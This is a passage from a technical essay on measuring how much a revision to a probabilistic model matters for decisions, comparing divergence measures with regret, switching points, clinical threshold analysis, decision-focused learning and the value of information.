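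The gap is widest when a revision deletes an outcome. Suppose a revision changes the probability of catastrophe from 0.0005 to zero. Its KL divergence relative to the old version is only 0.0005, a hundredth of revision A's. This divergence averages over outcomes under the new version, in which catastrophes never happen, so the missing outcome adds nothing. KL(old relative to new) is infinite, because a single catastrophe would refute the new version. A reviewer who computes only KL(new relative to old) could easily approve a revision that removes a catastrophe from the model.

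Adding an outcome has the opposite effect, making KL(new relative to old) infinite if the old version gave the outcome zero probability, whether its new probability is 0.003 or one in a trillion. The Chan-Darwiche distance is infinite for both additions and deletions. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite but can be tiny, as with the deleted catastrophe, where they are 0.0005 and about 0.0002.

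Analysts often avoid infinities by replacing each zero with a very small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. If the new version gives 0.003 to a catastrophe that the old version ruled out, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a KL divergence of 0.021, and replacing it with one in a trillion gives 0.062. I would not set a review limit on a result that depends so much on that choice. It is better to list every outcome that only one version rules out and have someone check each one.

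Some zero counts occur by chance, because rare events can be missing even from large samples, as Broniatowski and Stummer note. In 1,000 simulated runs of the old version, there is a 61% chance of no catastrophe, so a KL divergence computed from the counts could be infinite even though the model allows catastrophes. The reviewer needs to know whether the model excludes the outcome or the simulation just didn't produce it.

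### From total variation to a limit on regret

Total variation is the easiest of these measures to connect to decisions, because it limits how much an action's expected loss can change. It is the total amount of probability that a revision moves from some outcomes to others. The expected loss rises most if all of that probability moves from the outcome with the smallest loss to the outcome with the largest. The change in an action's expected loss is therefore at most the total variation times the difference between its largest and smallest losses.

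Regret involves two actions. Let a be the best action under the old version and b the best under the new one, and write L_old and L_new for expected loss under each version. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, use a standard argument that splits regret into three parts:

regret = L_new(a) − L_new(b)

= [L_new(a) − L_old(a)] + [L_old(a) − L_old(b)] + [L_old(b) − L_new(b)]

The middle part can't be positive, because a was the best action under the old version. Each of the other two is a change in the expected loss of a single action, so it is at most the total variation times the range of losses. This gives

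regret ≤ 2 × total variation × range of losses

where the range is the widest for any available action. For revision B the three parts are 2.5, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the actual regret of 2. The range of losses is 1,000, so the limit is 2 × 0.0025 × 1,000 = 5.

That is fairly close to the limit, and for some decisions the regret equals it. Suppose someone has to choose between two bets on a coin, one that loses 1,000 on heads and one that loses 1,000 on tails. The old version gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bets are equally good, and the person picks the one that loses on heads. The new version gives heads a probability of 0.5025, so the total variation is 0.0025, the same as for revision B. Under the new version, the chosen bet has an expected loss of 502.5 and the other has 497.5, so the regret from keeping the chosen bet is exactly 5.

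For revision A the limit is 300 but the actual regret is zero, because the limit has to allow for the 0.15 of probability having gone to the catastrophe, when it actually went to a fault that costs 2. The limit is most useful for approving revisions. A reviewer who would tolerate a regret of 1 could approve revision C, whose limit is 0.9, without calculating any expected losses.

Besbes and colleagues also derive a similar limit from Wasserstein distance. The limit is twice the distance times the fastest rate at which any action's loss changes along the scale. On the operator's loss scale that rate is 1, so the limits are 0.6 for A, 5 for B and 0.9 for C. The limit for A improves greatly because the calculation now reflects where the probability moved.

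The Wasserstein limit fails when a small change in the outcome can make the loss jump. Suppose the old version predicts that every customer will pay up to 10 for a product, and the new version predicts 9.99. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01. If the new version is right, a seller who keeps the price at 10 will sell nothing, and the regret is 9.99 per customer. Besbes and colleagues prove that in pricing problems regret can remain large however small the Wasserstein distance gets. For a shop deciding how much stock to order, where a small error adds only a small loss, regret shrinks in proportion to the distance. Safety limits often behave more like prices, because losses can jump once a limit is crossed, as when water rises over the top of a flood barrier.

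### What Pinsker's inequality loses

A reviewer who knows only the KL divergence can still get a limit on total variation from Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

For revision B this gives √(0.0029 / 2), or 0.038, which is 15 times the true value of 0.0025. The limit on regret is then 2 × 0.038 × 1,000, or about 76, while the actual regret is 2.

| | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
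| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual regret | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit from Wasserstein distance | 0.6 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Limit from total variation | 300 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Limit from KL and Pinsker's inequality | 316 | 76 | 26 |

Guaranteeing a regret below 1 in this way requires a KL divergence under 0.0000005. Revision C is harmless and has the smallest KL divergence of the three, but its divergence is still about 670 times that limit.

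Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for the coin, where moving heads from 0.5 to 0.5025 produces a KL divergence of 0.0000125. Revision B moves the same amount of probability, but its KL divergence is 230 times larger because the probability it changes starts so close to zero. Someone who sees only the KL divergence can't tell whether it came from a small shift near zero or a larger shift near 0.5, so they have to assume the larger one.

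Both the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) and *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) give versions that are tighter for small probabilities. The latter explains that any version that holds for all probabilities must be very loose for some small ones. If q, the larger of an event's old and new probabilities, is below one half, then the probability changes by at most √(2 × q × (1 − q) × KL). With q = 0.003, this gives 0.0041 for revision B, which would lower the limit on regret from 76 to about 8. However, a reviewer who knows that the new probability is 0.003 could presumably look up the old one and subtract to get the exact change.

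The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is tighter than Pinsker's when the KL divergence is above about 1.6 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). The revisions here are far below that. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) points out that total variation puts no general upper limit on KL divergence. KL can be infinite even when total variation is small, for example when an outcome's probability rises from zero to one in a trillion.

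Beiglböck and Zona study a stricter form of total variation for models that unfold over time. It matches the two versions of the model step by step, using only what has happened so far. Their equivalent of Pinsker's limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is ten times larger for 100 steps than for one. They show that this growth is unavoidable.

### Limits on changes in odds

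Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche developed their distance for Bayesian networks, which store a table of probabilities for each variable, given the variables that directly influence it. An edit to one table can affect many of the network's conclusions, and they wanted a limit that would cover all of them. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) state that if the distance between two versions of a network is d, the odds of any event, with or without evidence, can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^d.

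Let M be the largest ratio of new to old probability for any outcome, and m the smallest. An event's probability is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities, so the ratio for any event also lies between m and M. The odds between two events can therefore change by a factor of at most M/m, which equals e^d. The same bound holds given evidence, because the odds of a fault given a storm are the odds between two events, "storm and fault" and "storm and no fault".

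In terms of probabilities, an event that had probability p under the old version has at most this probability under the new one:

p × e^d / (p × (e^d − 1) + 1)

For revision A, d is 0.65 and e^d is about 1.91. The catastrophe had a probability of 0.0005, so under A it can't exceed 0.00095, which is below the operator's threshold of 0.001. The distance alone therefore shows that A leaves the operator's decision unchanged. The same is true of any revision with a distance below 0.69, the log of the factor by which the odds would have to rise to reach the threshold. B and C have distances of 1.80 and 2.30, so the distance can't rule out a change in the decision for either. C does leave the decision unchanged, but the distance can't show this because it doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

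KL divergence can provide a test of this kind for one named event. Raising the catastrophe's probability from 0.0005 to 0.001 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.00019, so any revision below that is safe for the operator. All three revisions are above it, however, and the threshold for a given change in odds gets lower as events get rarer. Raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies the odds by 1,000 but requires a KL divergence of only 0.000006. No KL threshold above zero can limit the change in odds for every event in every model.

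The difference matters most for conditional probabilities. Suppose revision B applied only on the 2% of days that are stormy. The overall KL divergence would shrink to about 0.00006 and pass the test above, even though the revision would lead an operator who checks the forecast to take the precaution on those days. The Chan-Darwiche distance would still be 1.80.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in machine learning. It compares models, including language models, using a distance that also depends on differences in log probabilities. KL divergence gives an upper bound on this distance if every probability in both models stays above some minimum, but the bound is very loose when the minimum is small. For revision B, with a minimum of 0.0005, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 36, while the actual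 distance is about 1.5. The paper also shows that the bound can't be improved much and that using Jensen-Shannon divergence instead doesn't help.

The Chan-Darwiche distance has the opposite weakness, since it can be large even when total variation is small. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, study the same distance d, which mathematicians call the Hilbert metric. They prove that total variation is at most tanh(d/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and that no tighter limit holds in general. For revision B this limit is 0.42, about 170 times the actual total variation. A reviewer who wants to limit regret should compute total variation directly.

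Chan and Darwiche used their distance to choose between edits. In one of their examples, a network estimates the probability that someone has tampered with a fire alarm, given that there is smoke and people are leaving the building. They wanted to lower the estimate from 2.87% to 2.5%. They could cut one number, the probability that tampering without a fire sets off the alarm, from 85% to 67.7%, for a distance of 0.995. Or they could make smaller changes to all the numbers in the alarm's table, for a distance of 0.445. The second edit changes more numbers but guarantees less disturbance elsewhere in the network, where a probability of 50% could rise to at most 61%, compared with 73% after the first.

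*The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) reports that calculating either the Chan-Darwiche distance or KL divergence over a whole network is intractable in general. But when a revision changes only one table, the Chan-Darwiche distance between the two networks equals the distance between the two tables, so the reviewer can ignore the rest of the model. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) attributes the measure's wide use to this shortcut. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) describes free software that computes both measures for an original network and an edited one.

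## Checking whether the best action changes

Divergences bound regret, but some of the bounds are very loose. A reviewer who knows the available actions and their losses can compute regret directly. For a small model, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Computing regret

The reviewer calculates each action's expected loss under the old and new versions of the model to find the best action under each version. Regret is how much higher the expected loss of the old choice is than that of the new choice, with both calculated under the new version. Under revision B, the expected loss is 3.6 without the precaution and 1.6 with it, so keeping the old choice has a regret of 2. Revisions A and C don't change the best action, so their regret is zero.

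| Revision | Lowest expected loss, old version | Lowest expected loss, new version | Regret from keeping the old action | Extra loss from switching if the old version is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

Expected loss can change without changing the best action. Under revision A, the operator should expect to lose 0.30 more per day, which may matter for a budget but not for the choice of action. The best action can also change even when choosing the wrong one would add little expected loss. If a revision moves the catastrophe's probability from 0.00099 to 0.00101, the operator should start taking the precaution, but the regret from not doing so is only 0.01 because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold.

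Regret is measured per decision, so the reviewer also needs to know how often the user makes that decision. If an automated controller makes a choice every second, a regret of 0.01 per choice adds up to about 315,000 a year.

If the user will learn something before acting, the reviewer should compare rules for acting rather than single actions. In the earlier example, adding storms to the operator's model doesn't change the best action if the operator has no weather forecast, so the regret is zero. With a forecast, the operator can take the precaution only on stormy days, when it saves an average of 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 19. Storms occur on 2% of days, so the regret from never taking the precaution is 0.38 per day.

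When a system has too many possible plans to list, one solution is to fix a sample of plans and have both versions of the model choose from it. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) does this for planners that predict the results of a robot's movements. At each starting point, it draws 128 candidate plans and runs every one in a simulator, so all the models choose from the same plans and the result of each plan is known.

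### Sensitivity analysis and switching points

Analysts often use one-way sensitivity analysis to see how a decision would respond to hypothetical changes. They move one input across a plausible range, hold the others fixed, and check whether the best action changes. A tornado chart displays the results as horizontal bars, one per input, with the longest at the top.

It matters what the bars measure. Here are two possibilities for the operator, starting from the old version:

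| Input | Range | Expected loss without the precaution | Net saving from the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a fault | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.70 to 1.50 | −0.5 throughout |
| Probability of a catastrophe | 0.0002 to 0.0008 | 0.80 to 1.40 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | 600 to 1,800 | 0.90 to 1.50 | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.10 throughout | −0.9 to −0.1 |

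A chart of expected loss would put the probability of a fault at the top, although that probability does not affect the choice, and would have no bar for the cost of the precaution. A chart of the net saving puts the cost of the precaution first and has no bar for the probability of a fault, so it is better for checking whether the best action changes.

None of the ranges for the net saving reaches zero in the one-way analysis, which suggests that the operator can safely go without the precaution. But if the catastrophe's probability is 0.0008 and its cost is 1,800, both within their ranges, the precaution gives a net saving of 1.44 − 1 = 0.44. A two-way analysis would show this, because it varies two inputs together and marks the best action for each combination, usually on a grid.

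Checking the parts of a revision one at a time can fail in the same way. Suppose the old version calculates its 0.0005 by multiplying a 0.01 chance of a power surge by a 0.05 chance that the protection fails. One edit raises the first number to 0.018 and another raises the second to 0.09. Either edit alone gives 0.0009, which is below the operator's threshold of 0.001, but together they give 0.00162, which is above it.

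An input's switching point is the value at which the best action changes when everything else is held fixed. For the old version, the switching points are 0.001 for the catastrophe's probability, 2,000 for its cost and 0.5 for the cost of the precaution. The fault has no switching point. All three are a factor of two from the current values, but they aren't equally worrying. The operator probably knows the cost of the precaution almost exactly, but could easily be wrong about the catastrophe's probability by a factor of two.

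### Threshold analysis in clinical guidelines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England's health service, has used switching points to test its recommendations. Many guidelines rest on a network meta-analysis, which combines trials of different pairs of treatments into one consistent set of estimates. Reviewers commonly use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence behind each estimate from high to very low quality. A low rating means an estimate could be wrong, but correcting it might not change the recommendation.

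Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, tested this on two published analyses. They shifted one estimate at a time up and down in small steps, rerunning the analysis to see when the recommended treatment changed. For 3 of the 10 estimates in the analysis of weight-loss programmes and 6 of the 16 in the analysis of osteoporosis drugs, a plausible bias in that estimate alone could change the recommendation.

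The results had no apparent relation to the GRADE ratings. For example, the comparison between low-carbohydrate diets and a programme called LEARN had a GRADE rating of low quality, but its estimate would have to be wrong by 4.5 kg to change the recommendation. An error of about 1 kg was enough to change it in one of the estimates that separated the leading low-fat diets from low-carbohydrate diets, which came a close second.

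These counts depend on how large a bias is considered plausible. Caldwell and colleagues used limits of 1 kg for weight loss and 0.5 in log odds for hip fractures, which is a 65% change in the odds. They called the second limit conservative because hip fractures are hard to misdiagnose and research on biased trials had found smaller effects for such outcomes. The count for osteoporosis falls from six to three with a limit of 0.4, and to one with a limit of 0.3.

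Rerunning the analysis for every step is slow. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced the reruns with a formula. For each rival treatment, the change needed in an estimate is

change needed = the recommended treatment's lead ÷ how much the lead shrinks per unit change in the estimate

If a treatment leads another by 0.3, and the lead shrinks by 0.2 for each unit of change in one trial's result, that result would have to change by 1.5 for the two to tie. The analyst repeats this for every other treatment and keeps the smallest change in each direction. These two limits form an invariant interval, within which the result can move without changing the recommendation. Some intervals have no limit on one side, for instance because no amount of extra evidence in favour of the leading treatment will stop it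 from leading.

Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, applied the formula to two NICE guidelines. The one on social anxiety covered 41 treatments and 100 studies. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine ranked first on effectiveness alone. Studies had directly compared 84 pairs of treatments, but only five of those comparisons could change which treatment ranked first by moving less than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally consider a large effect. In all five cases, cognitive therapy on its own would rank first. A panel could therefore concentrate on those five comparisons.

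The migraine guideline was much less secure. It recommended any drug that prevented at least half a headache day per month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified, and a change of 0.09 days in one comparison, or about two hours a month, would have added a fourth. However, the fourth drug would have had to work better than it appeared to in its trial, and bias usually makes a drug look better than it is. The direction of a change therefore matters as much as its size, and judging which direction is likely requires knowledge of the evidence.

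Varying one estimate at a time can miss small combined changes that alter the best choice, as in the operator's model. In the 2017 paper's example, which compares drugs for dissolving blood clots, one trial supplied two of the estimates. If only the second estimate changes, it must shift by 5.28 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by nearly 200, before drug 5 becomes the best choice. If both change, shifts of 0.14 and 0.02 are enough. Phillippo and colleagues draw the region where the best choice stays the same as a polygon for two estimates. They can't draw it for more than three, so they suggest reporting the nearest point on each boundary.

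Researchers have since applied the method outside drug treatment. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* found that advice on preventing falls among young children was robust, while advice on preventing poisoning could change with a small shift in the evidence. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) explains how to use a related kind of threshold to judge whether a benefit or harm is large.

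A guideline panel has to judge how wrong each estimate could be, but someone reviewing a model revision knows exactly how far each input has moved. If only one input has changed, the reviewer can check the revision against the old version's invariant intervals, which can be computed once and reused for later revisions. If several inputs have changed, the reviewer has to recompute the expected losses.

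### Decision regions

Switching points generalise to problems with many uncertain numbers and many possible actions. These problems are studied in decision-focused learning, a branch of operations research that trains prediction models to produce good decisions rather than accurate predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, June 2026), a tutorial, introduces the field with a choice between two routes. The first always costs 1. The cost of the second depends on conditions such as the weather, represented by a number x between 0 and 8. The second route costs more than the first when x is below about 1 and is worth taking otherwise.

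Liu fits two straight lines to the same cost data. One follows the data much more closely, but it crosses a cost of 1 at x = 4, so a driver using it would avoid the second route in many conditions where that route is cheaper. The other line fits poorly but crosses a cost of 1 in about the right place, so it leads to nearly optimal choices.

With more routes, the possible sets of costs divide into regions, one for each best route. These regions are cones when the expected loss is a sum of costs, as it is for routes, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best route unchanged. If a revision keeps the costs in the same region, the old route is still best, so keeping it causes no regret, however large the revision is.

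If fault prevention is also available at a cost of 0.8, the reviewer can plot the catastrophe's probability on one axis, with a line at 0.001, and the fault's probability on the other, with a line at 0.4. The lines create four regions, and a different combination of the two precautions is best for the operator in each. Revision A crosses the line for faults, B crosses the line for catastrophes, and C crosses neither.

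The distance to the nearest boundary also determines how precise an estimate needs to be. If every plausible value lies in the same region, more precision can't change the decision. The operator needs only about 18,000 simulation runs to put the old version's estimate for the catastrophe three standard errors below the threshold, compared with 200,000 for an estimate accurate to about 10%.

Liu calls KL divergence and Wasserstein distance "decision blind" because neither depends on where these boundaries lie. In the route example, adding 5 to the second route's cost whenever x is below 1 produces a large value on both measures, but the driver was already avoiding that route in those conditions, so the best action stays the same. A tiny shift across a boundary changes the best action but produces only a small value on both measures. Distributions with very different shapes can also lead to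 the same action. A shop that keeps 70% of each item's price as profit should order enough stock to meet demand 70% of the time. Liu shows three such demand distributions for which that quantity is 10 units, so the shop should order 10 units under all three.

A distance can be built to take decisions into account. Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* that every loss function produces its own divergence, which is the extra expected loss from choosing the best action for the wrong distribution. This is the regret computed above. Their own contribution is for users who make a separate decision for each of many people or sites but see only the overall distribution before and after a change.

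Suppose 10 of an operator's 100 sites need a precaution this year, and 10 will need it next year. If they are the same 10, the operator can keep the old plan without loss. If next year's 10 are unrelated to this year's, about 9 sites will go without a precaution they need and about 9 will have one they don't. The totals are the same in both cases. Liu and Liu's distance is calculated for the most favourable case, so it gives the smallest regret compatible with the totals. If this minimum is above what the user will tolerate, the plan needs revising. A low minimum doesn't show that the old plan is still good, because the actual regret may be higher. In data on people with Parkinson's disease, the regret calculated by following individual patients was higher than the minimum.

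Most of this theory covers problems in which the uncertain numbers are costs that add up, so only their averages matter. Safety problems often involve uncertain limits instead, such as how much load a power line can carry. Liu warns that a plan that respects the average limit may break the actual limit in many cases. The reviewer then needs the whole distribution, because a check on the average could miss the change that matters.

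### Accurate models that choose badly

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether models with similar prediction errors lead to similar decisions. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) compared 55 models on a task in which a simulated agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They built most of the models by adding controlled amounts of noise to a perfect one. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six affect the task, and the other six describe distractions, such as an object that wanders at random.

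Two of the models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time using the model with errors only in the distractions, but 37% of the time using the one with most of its errors in the relevant numbers. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between success and total error was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers. Small errors in the relevant numbers didn't affect success, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Success fell sharply once errors were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell.

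Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. When the researchers changed the rules so that a colour determined which of two goals was safe, previously harmless errors in the colour became harmful. They knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the grid. They also tried to estimate relevance from a learned model but reported a negative result, so this measure can't yet replace running the planner.

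*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a case in which the best-fitting model leads to the wrong choice every time. Two options have success rates of 0.8 and 0.3. Each run produces a record with one entry for success and ten for signs of progress, which are positive with probability 0.1 for the better option and 0.9 for the worse one. If the model must use a single probability for all 11 entries in an option's record, the best fit is about 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse. Choosing the option with the higher fitted probability means choosing the worse one, for a regret of 0.5. Fitting the same kind of model to the success entry alone leads to the right choice.

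The case is artificial, and it isn't clear how often such reversals occur in practice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) found signs of one in a planning task and then ran a preregistered test on new starting points. The preregistered prediction was that one group of models would have higher error on one measure but lower regret. At both planning horizons tested, the interval for the difference in regret included zero. Models with similar errors can clearly lead to different decisions, at least in controlled examples, but these results don't justify assuming that an accurate model is probably a bad planner.

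### A language model altered by preference training

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examines how a single revision to a model affected its probabilities and then the choice of action. A small language model reads a description of a robot's planned push and gives probabilities to 12 outcomes. The robot pushes a cube towards a goal past an object that it mustn't touch. Nine of the outcomes are hazards, in which the robot touches the object or drops the cube. The researchers simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the true probabilities. At the start, the model's estimated probability of a hazard was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on layouts it hadn't seen.

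They then trained the model on comparisons. A judge chose which of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened, and a standard method, the Bradley-Terry objective, trained the model to give the winner a higher probability than the loser. An outcome can win by resembling what happened even if it never happens itself. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 simulations had produced. A control method that used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule didn't cause this shift.

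To measure the effect on decisions, Shi and colleagues kept the rule that the robot had used before the training, which was to go ahead if the predicted probability of a hazard was at most 0.23. For a simple choice between pushing and not pushing, their formula for regret is

regret = |true hazard probability − threshold| if the model's action is wrong, and 0 otherwise

The altered model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% for the original. It wrongly approved none, while the original had wrongly approved pushes 3.7% of the time. Overall, the robot earned 3.2 fewer points per decision than with the control method, on a scale where a certain success is worth 100 points and a hazard subtracts 300.

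A higher threshold removed this loss, but choosing one required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers also ran a test without a threshold, in which each model picked the most promising push for a layout or rejected them all. The altered model's regret was 4.7 points higher than the control's in one run and 5.9 points higher in another.

A simpler check that looked only for changes in the most likely outcome would have found very little, because the altered model's most likely outcome was correct in 94–95% of cases, almost the same as before. KL divergence from the true probabilities rose from 0.025 to between 0.43 and 0.48 nats, which is a clear warning but gives little indication of how much worse the decisions became. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen below the table top and was still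 on the table, and all four counted as hazards. When the researchers removed these and repeated the training, about 29 points of probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred. But the average loss under the fixed threshold fell to 0.6 points, which could have been chance, and regret in the choice of push was only 1.6 points higher than the control's.

The study also shows why a reviewer can't use regret to determine which version is right. In one case the true probability of a hazard was 20.0%, but it was 36.7% in the altered model. Going ahead has a regret of 36.7 − 23 = 13.7 points under the altered model. Under the true probability, going ahead is correct and cancelling the push has a regret of 3 points. A high regret shows that the choice between the versions matters, but in this case the new version was the worse one.

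The altered model's excess caution was sometimes useful. When the loss from a hazard was nine times the gain from a success, the model did 5 to 6 points better than the control, which had approved some dangerous pushes. Shi and colleagues call this an "accidental margin", and it didn't last when they trained on more comparisons. They tested one small model on one simulated task, and they didn't test whether such training can also make hazards look less likely than they are, which would be the more dangerous error.

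### Disputed losses and lost margins

The obvious objection to regret is that people disagree about losses and may leave out important actions. Nobody knows exactly what a catastrophe would cost, and the operator's figure of 1,000 determines the threshold. This is a real limitation, but often the reviewer can get around it by computing regret for a range of losses:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Regret, revision A | Regret, revision B | Regret, revision C |
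| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,900 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who disagree about how much a catastrophe would cost can still agree that revision A doesn't matter to this decision. Revision B matters only if the cost is between 333 and 2,000. Above 2,000, the operator was already taking the precaution under the old version, so learning that the risk is higher doesn't change the decision.

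Revision C's regret can never exceed 1, the price of the precaution, because if C is right, the operator at worst keeps paying for something unnecessary. But if a catastrophe costs 10,000 and the old version was right, dropping the precaution because of C raises the expected loss by 4. That is eight times the 0.5 that the operator saves if C is right. When a revision lowers a risk, the reviewer should always calculate how much acting on it would raise the expected loss if the old version was right.

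Leaving losses out of the calculation doesn't avoid the dispute. Total variation gives a 0.01 shift in probability the same weight whether it is towards a catastrophe or a minor fault, which is itself a judgement about losses, and one that few people would defend. Writing the losses down is more honest. This may be impossible when nobody has specified the decision yet, and reviewers then need some other safeguard.

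People can also disagree about the rule for choosing an action. Regret as defined here compares average losses, but many people will accept a worse average to avoid uncertainty. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, applied two rules to ten analyses from NICE guidelines. Choosing by average benefit led to between 4 and 14 recommended treatments per analysis. Also penalising uncertainty reduced that number by up to three, with a median reduction of two. They also found that NICE committees depart from average benefit in ad hoc ways. Reviewers should therefore agree on the rule before they see how a revision affects the decision, or they may be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

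Sometimes the stated losses are wrong, and then even a perfect model will lead to bad choices. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* splits a planner's regret into a part due to the model and a part due to the goal the planner was given. The model's part can be negative, because a model's errors sometimes offset a badly chosen goal. Correcting only the model would then make the results worse.

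A second objection is that the best action can stay the same while its margin over the alternative shrinks. Suppose a revision raises the catastrophe's probability from 0.0005 to 0.00095. The operator should still go without the precaution, so the regret is zero. But the gap between the two actions' expected losses falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the next small revision could reverse the choice. The reviewer should report this gap along with the regret. The gap stays at 0.5 under revision A and widens to 0.95 under revision C.

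The expected loss of the best action is also worth checking, because if it rises a lot while the best action stays the same, the list of actions may be too short. For example, revision A has no regret when the operator has only one precaution, but its regret would be 0.1 if fault prevention were available at a cost of 0.8.

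## The value of finding out which version is right

Calculating regret assumes that the new version's probabilities are correct, but often nobody knows whether they are. A reviewer can instead assign each version a probability of being right and calculate how much finding out before acting would reduce expected loss. The reviewer can then compare that reduction with the cost of a study or an audit.

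### Perfect information

Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Imagine a clairvoyant who will truthfully answer one question. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the most that someone should pay for the answer:

EVPI = lowest expected loss if acting now − average lowest expected loss if acting after the answer

The average is over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

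Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the old version or revision B is right, and gives B a weight of w. Going without the precaution has an expected loss of 1.1 if the old version is right and 3.6 if B is, for an average of 1.1 + 2.5w. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of 1.6 either way. An operator who knew which version was right would take the precaution only if it was B, for an average of 1.1 + 0.5w.

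| Weight on B | Weighted probability of catastrophe | Best action now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after the answer | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00075 | No precaution | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | Either | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00175 | Precaution | 1.60 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.00275 | Precaution | 1.60 | 1.55 | 0.05 |

Finding out which version is right is valuable because it prevents mistakes. When the weight w on B is low, the operator goes without the precaution, which loses 2 a day if B is right. When w is high, the operator takes the precaution, which loses 0.5 a day if the old version is right. The value of finding out is therefore the smaller of 2w and 0.5 × (1 − w) a day. It is highest at w = 0.2, where the weighted probability of catastrophe equals the decision threshold of 0.001.

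For revisions A and C the value is zero at every weight, because the operator should go without the precaution whichever version is right.

These values are per day. At a weight of 0.1, an immediate answer that stays useful for a year is worth 0.20 × 365, or 73. If an investigation would cost more than that, the operator should act without it.

A revision can matter a lot even when finding out whether it is right is worth little. At a weight of 0.9, the answer is worth only 0.05 a day because the operator is already fairly sure that the precaution is worth taking. But going on without the precaution would add 1.75 a day to the expected loss. So it makes sense to act on the revision without spending much on checking it.

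### Partial and sample information

Investigations usually resolve only some of the uncertainty. The expected value of partial perfect information is the value of learning some quantities exactly while the rest stay uncertain.

The value of checking two edits together is not always the sum of the values of checking each alone. The earlier pair of edits raises the chance of a power surge from 0.01 to 0.018 and the chance that the protection fails from 0.05 to 0.09. If each edit independently has a 10% chance of being right, learning that one is right would raise the expected probability of catastrophe to 0.00097. This is below the threshold, so checking either edit alone is worth nothing. Checking both is worth 0.0062, because there is a 1% chance that both are right, in which case the precaution would save 0.62.

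If each edit has a 50% chance of being right, checking one is worth 0.13 and checking both is worth 0.155, much less than double. Reviewers should therefore value checks on related edits as a group instead of adding up their separate values.

The expected value of sample information is the value of data that bear on the question without settling it. Suppose another site has records of 1,000 days without the precaution, and the weight on B is 0.1. Two or more catastrophes in the records would raise that weight above 0.2, so the operator should then take the precaution. The chance of this is about 80% if B is right and 9% if the old version is. The records are worth

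0.1 × 0.80 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.12

a day, compared with 0.20 for a certain answer. Records of 200 days would be worth about 0.05.

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) explains that data have value when they change the best choice. If the weight on B were 0.01, a single day's record would be worth nothing, because even a catastrophe that day would raise the weight only to about 0.06, which is too low to change the best choice.

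### A divergence built from a decision

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, define a family of divergences that depend on a set of actions and their losses. Let H(P) be the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under distribution P. Their Jensen-Shannon form is

D(old, new) = H(½ old + ½ new) − ½ × [H(old) + H(new)]

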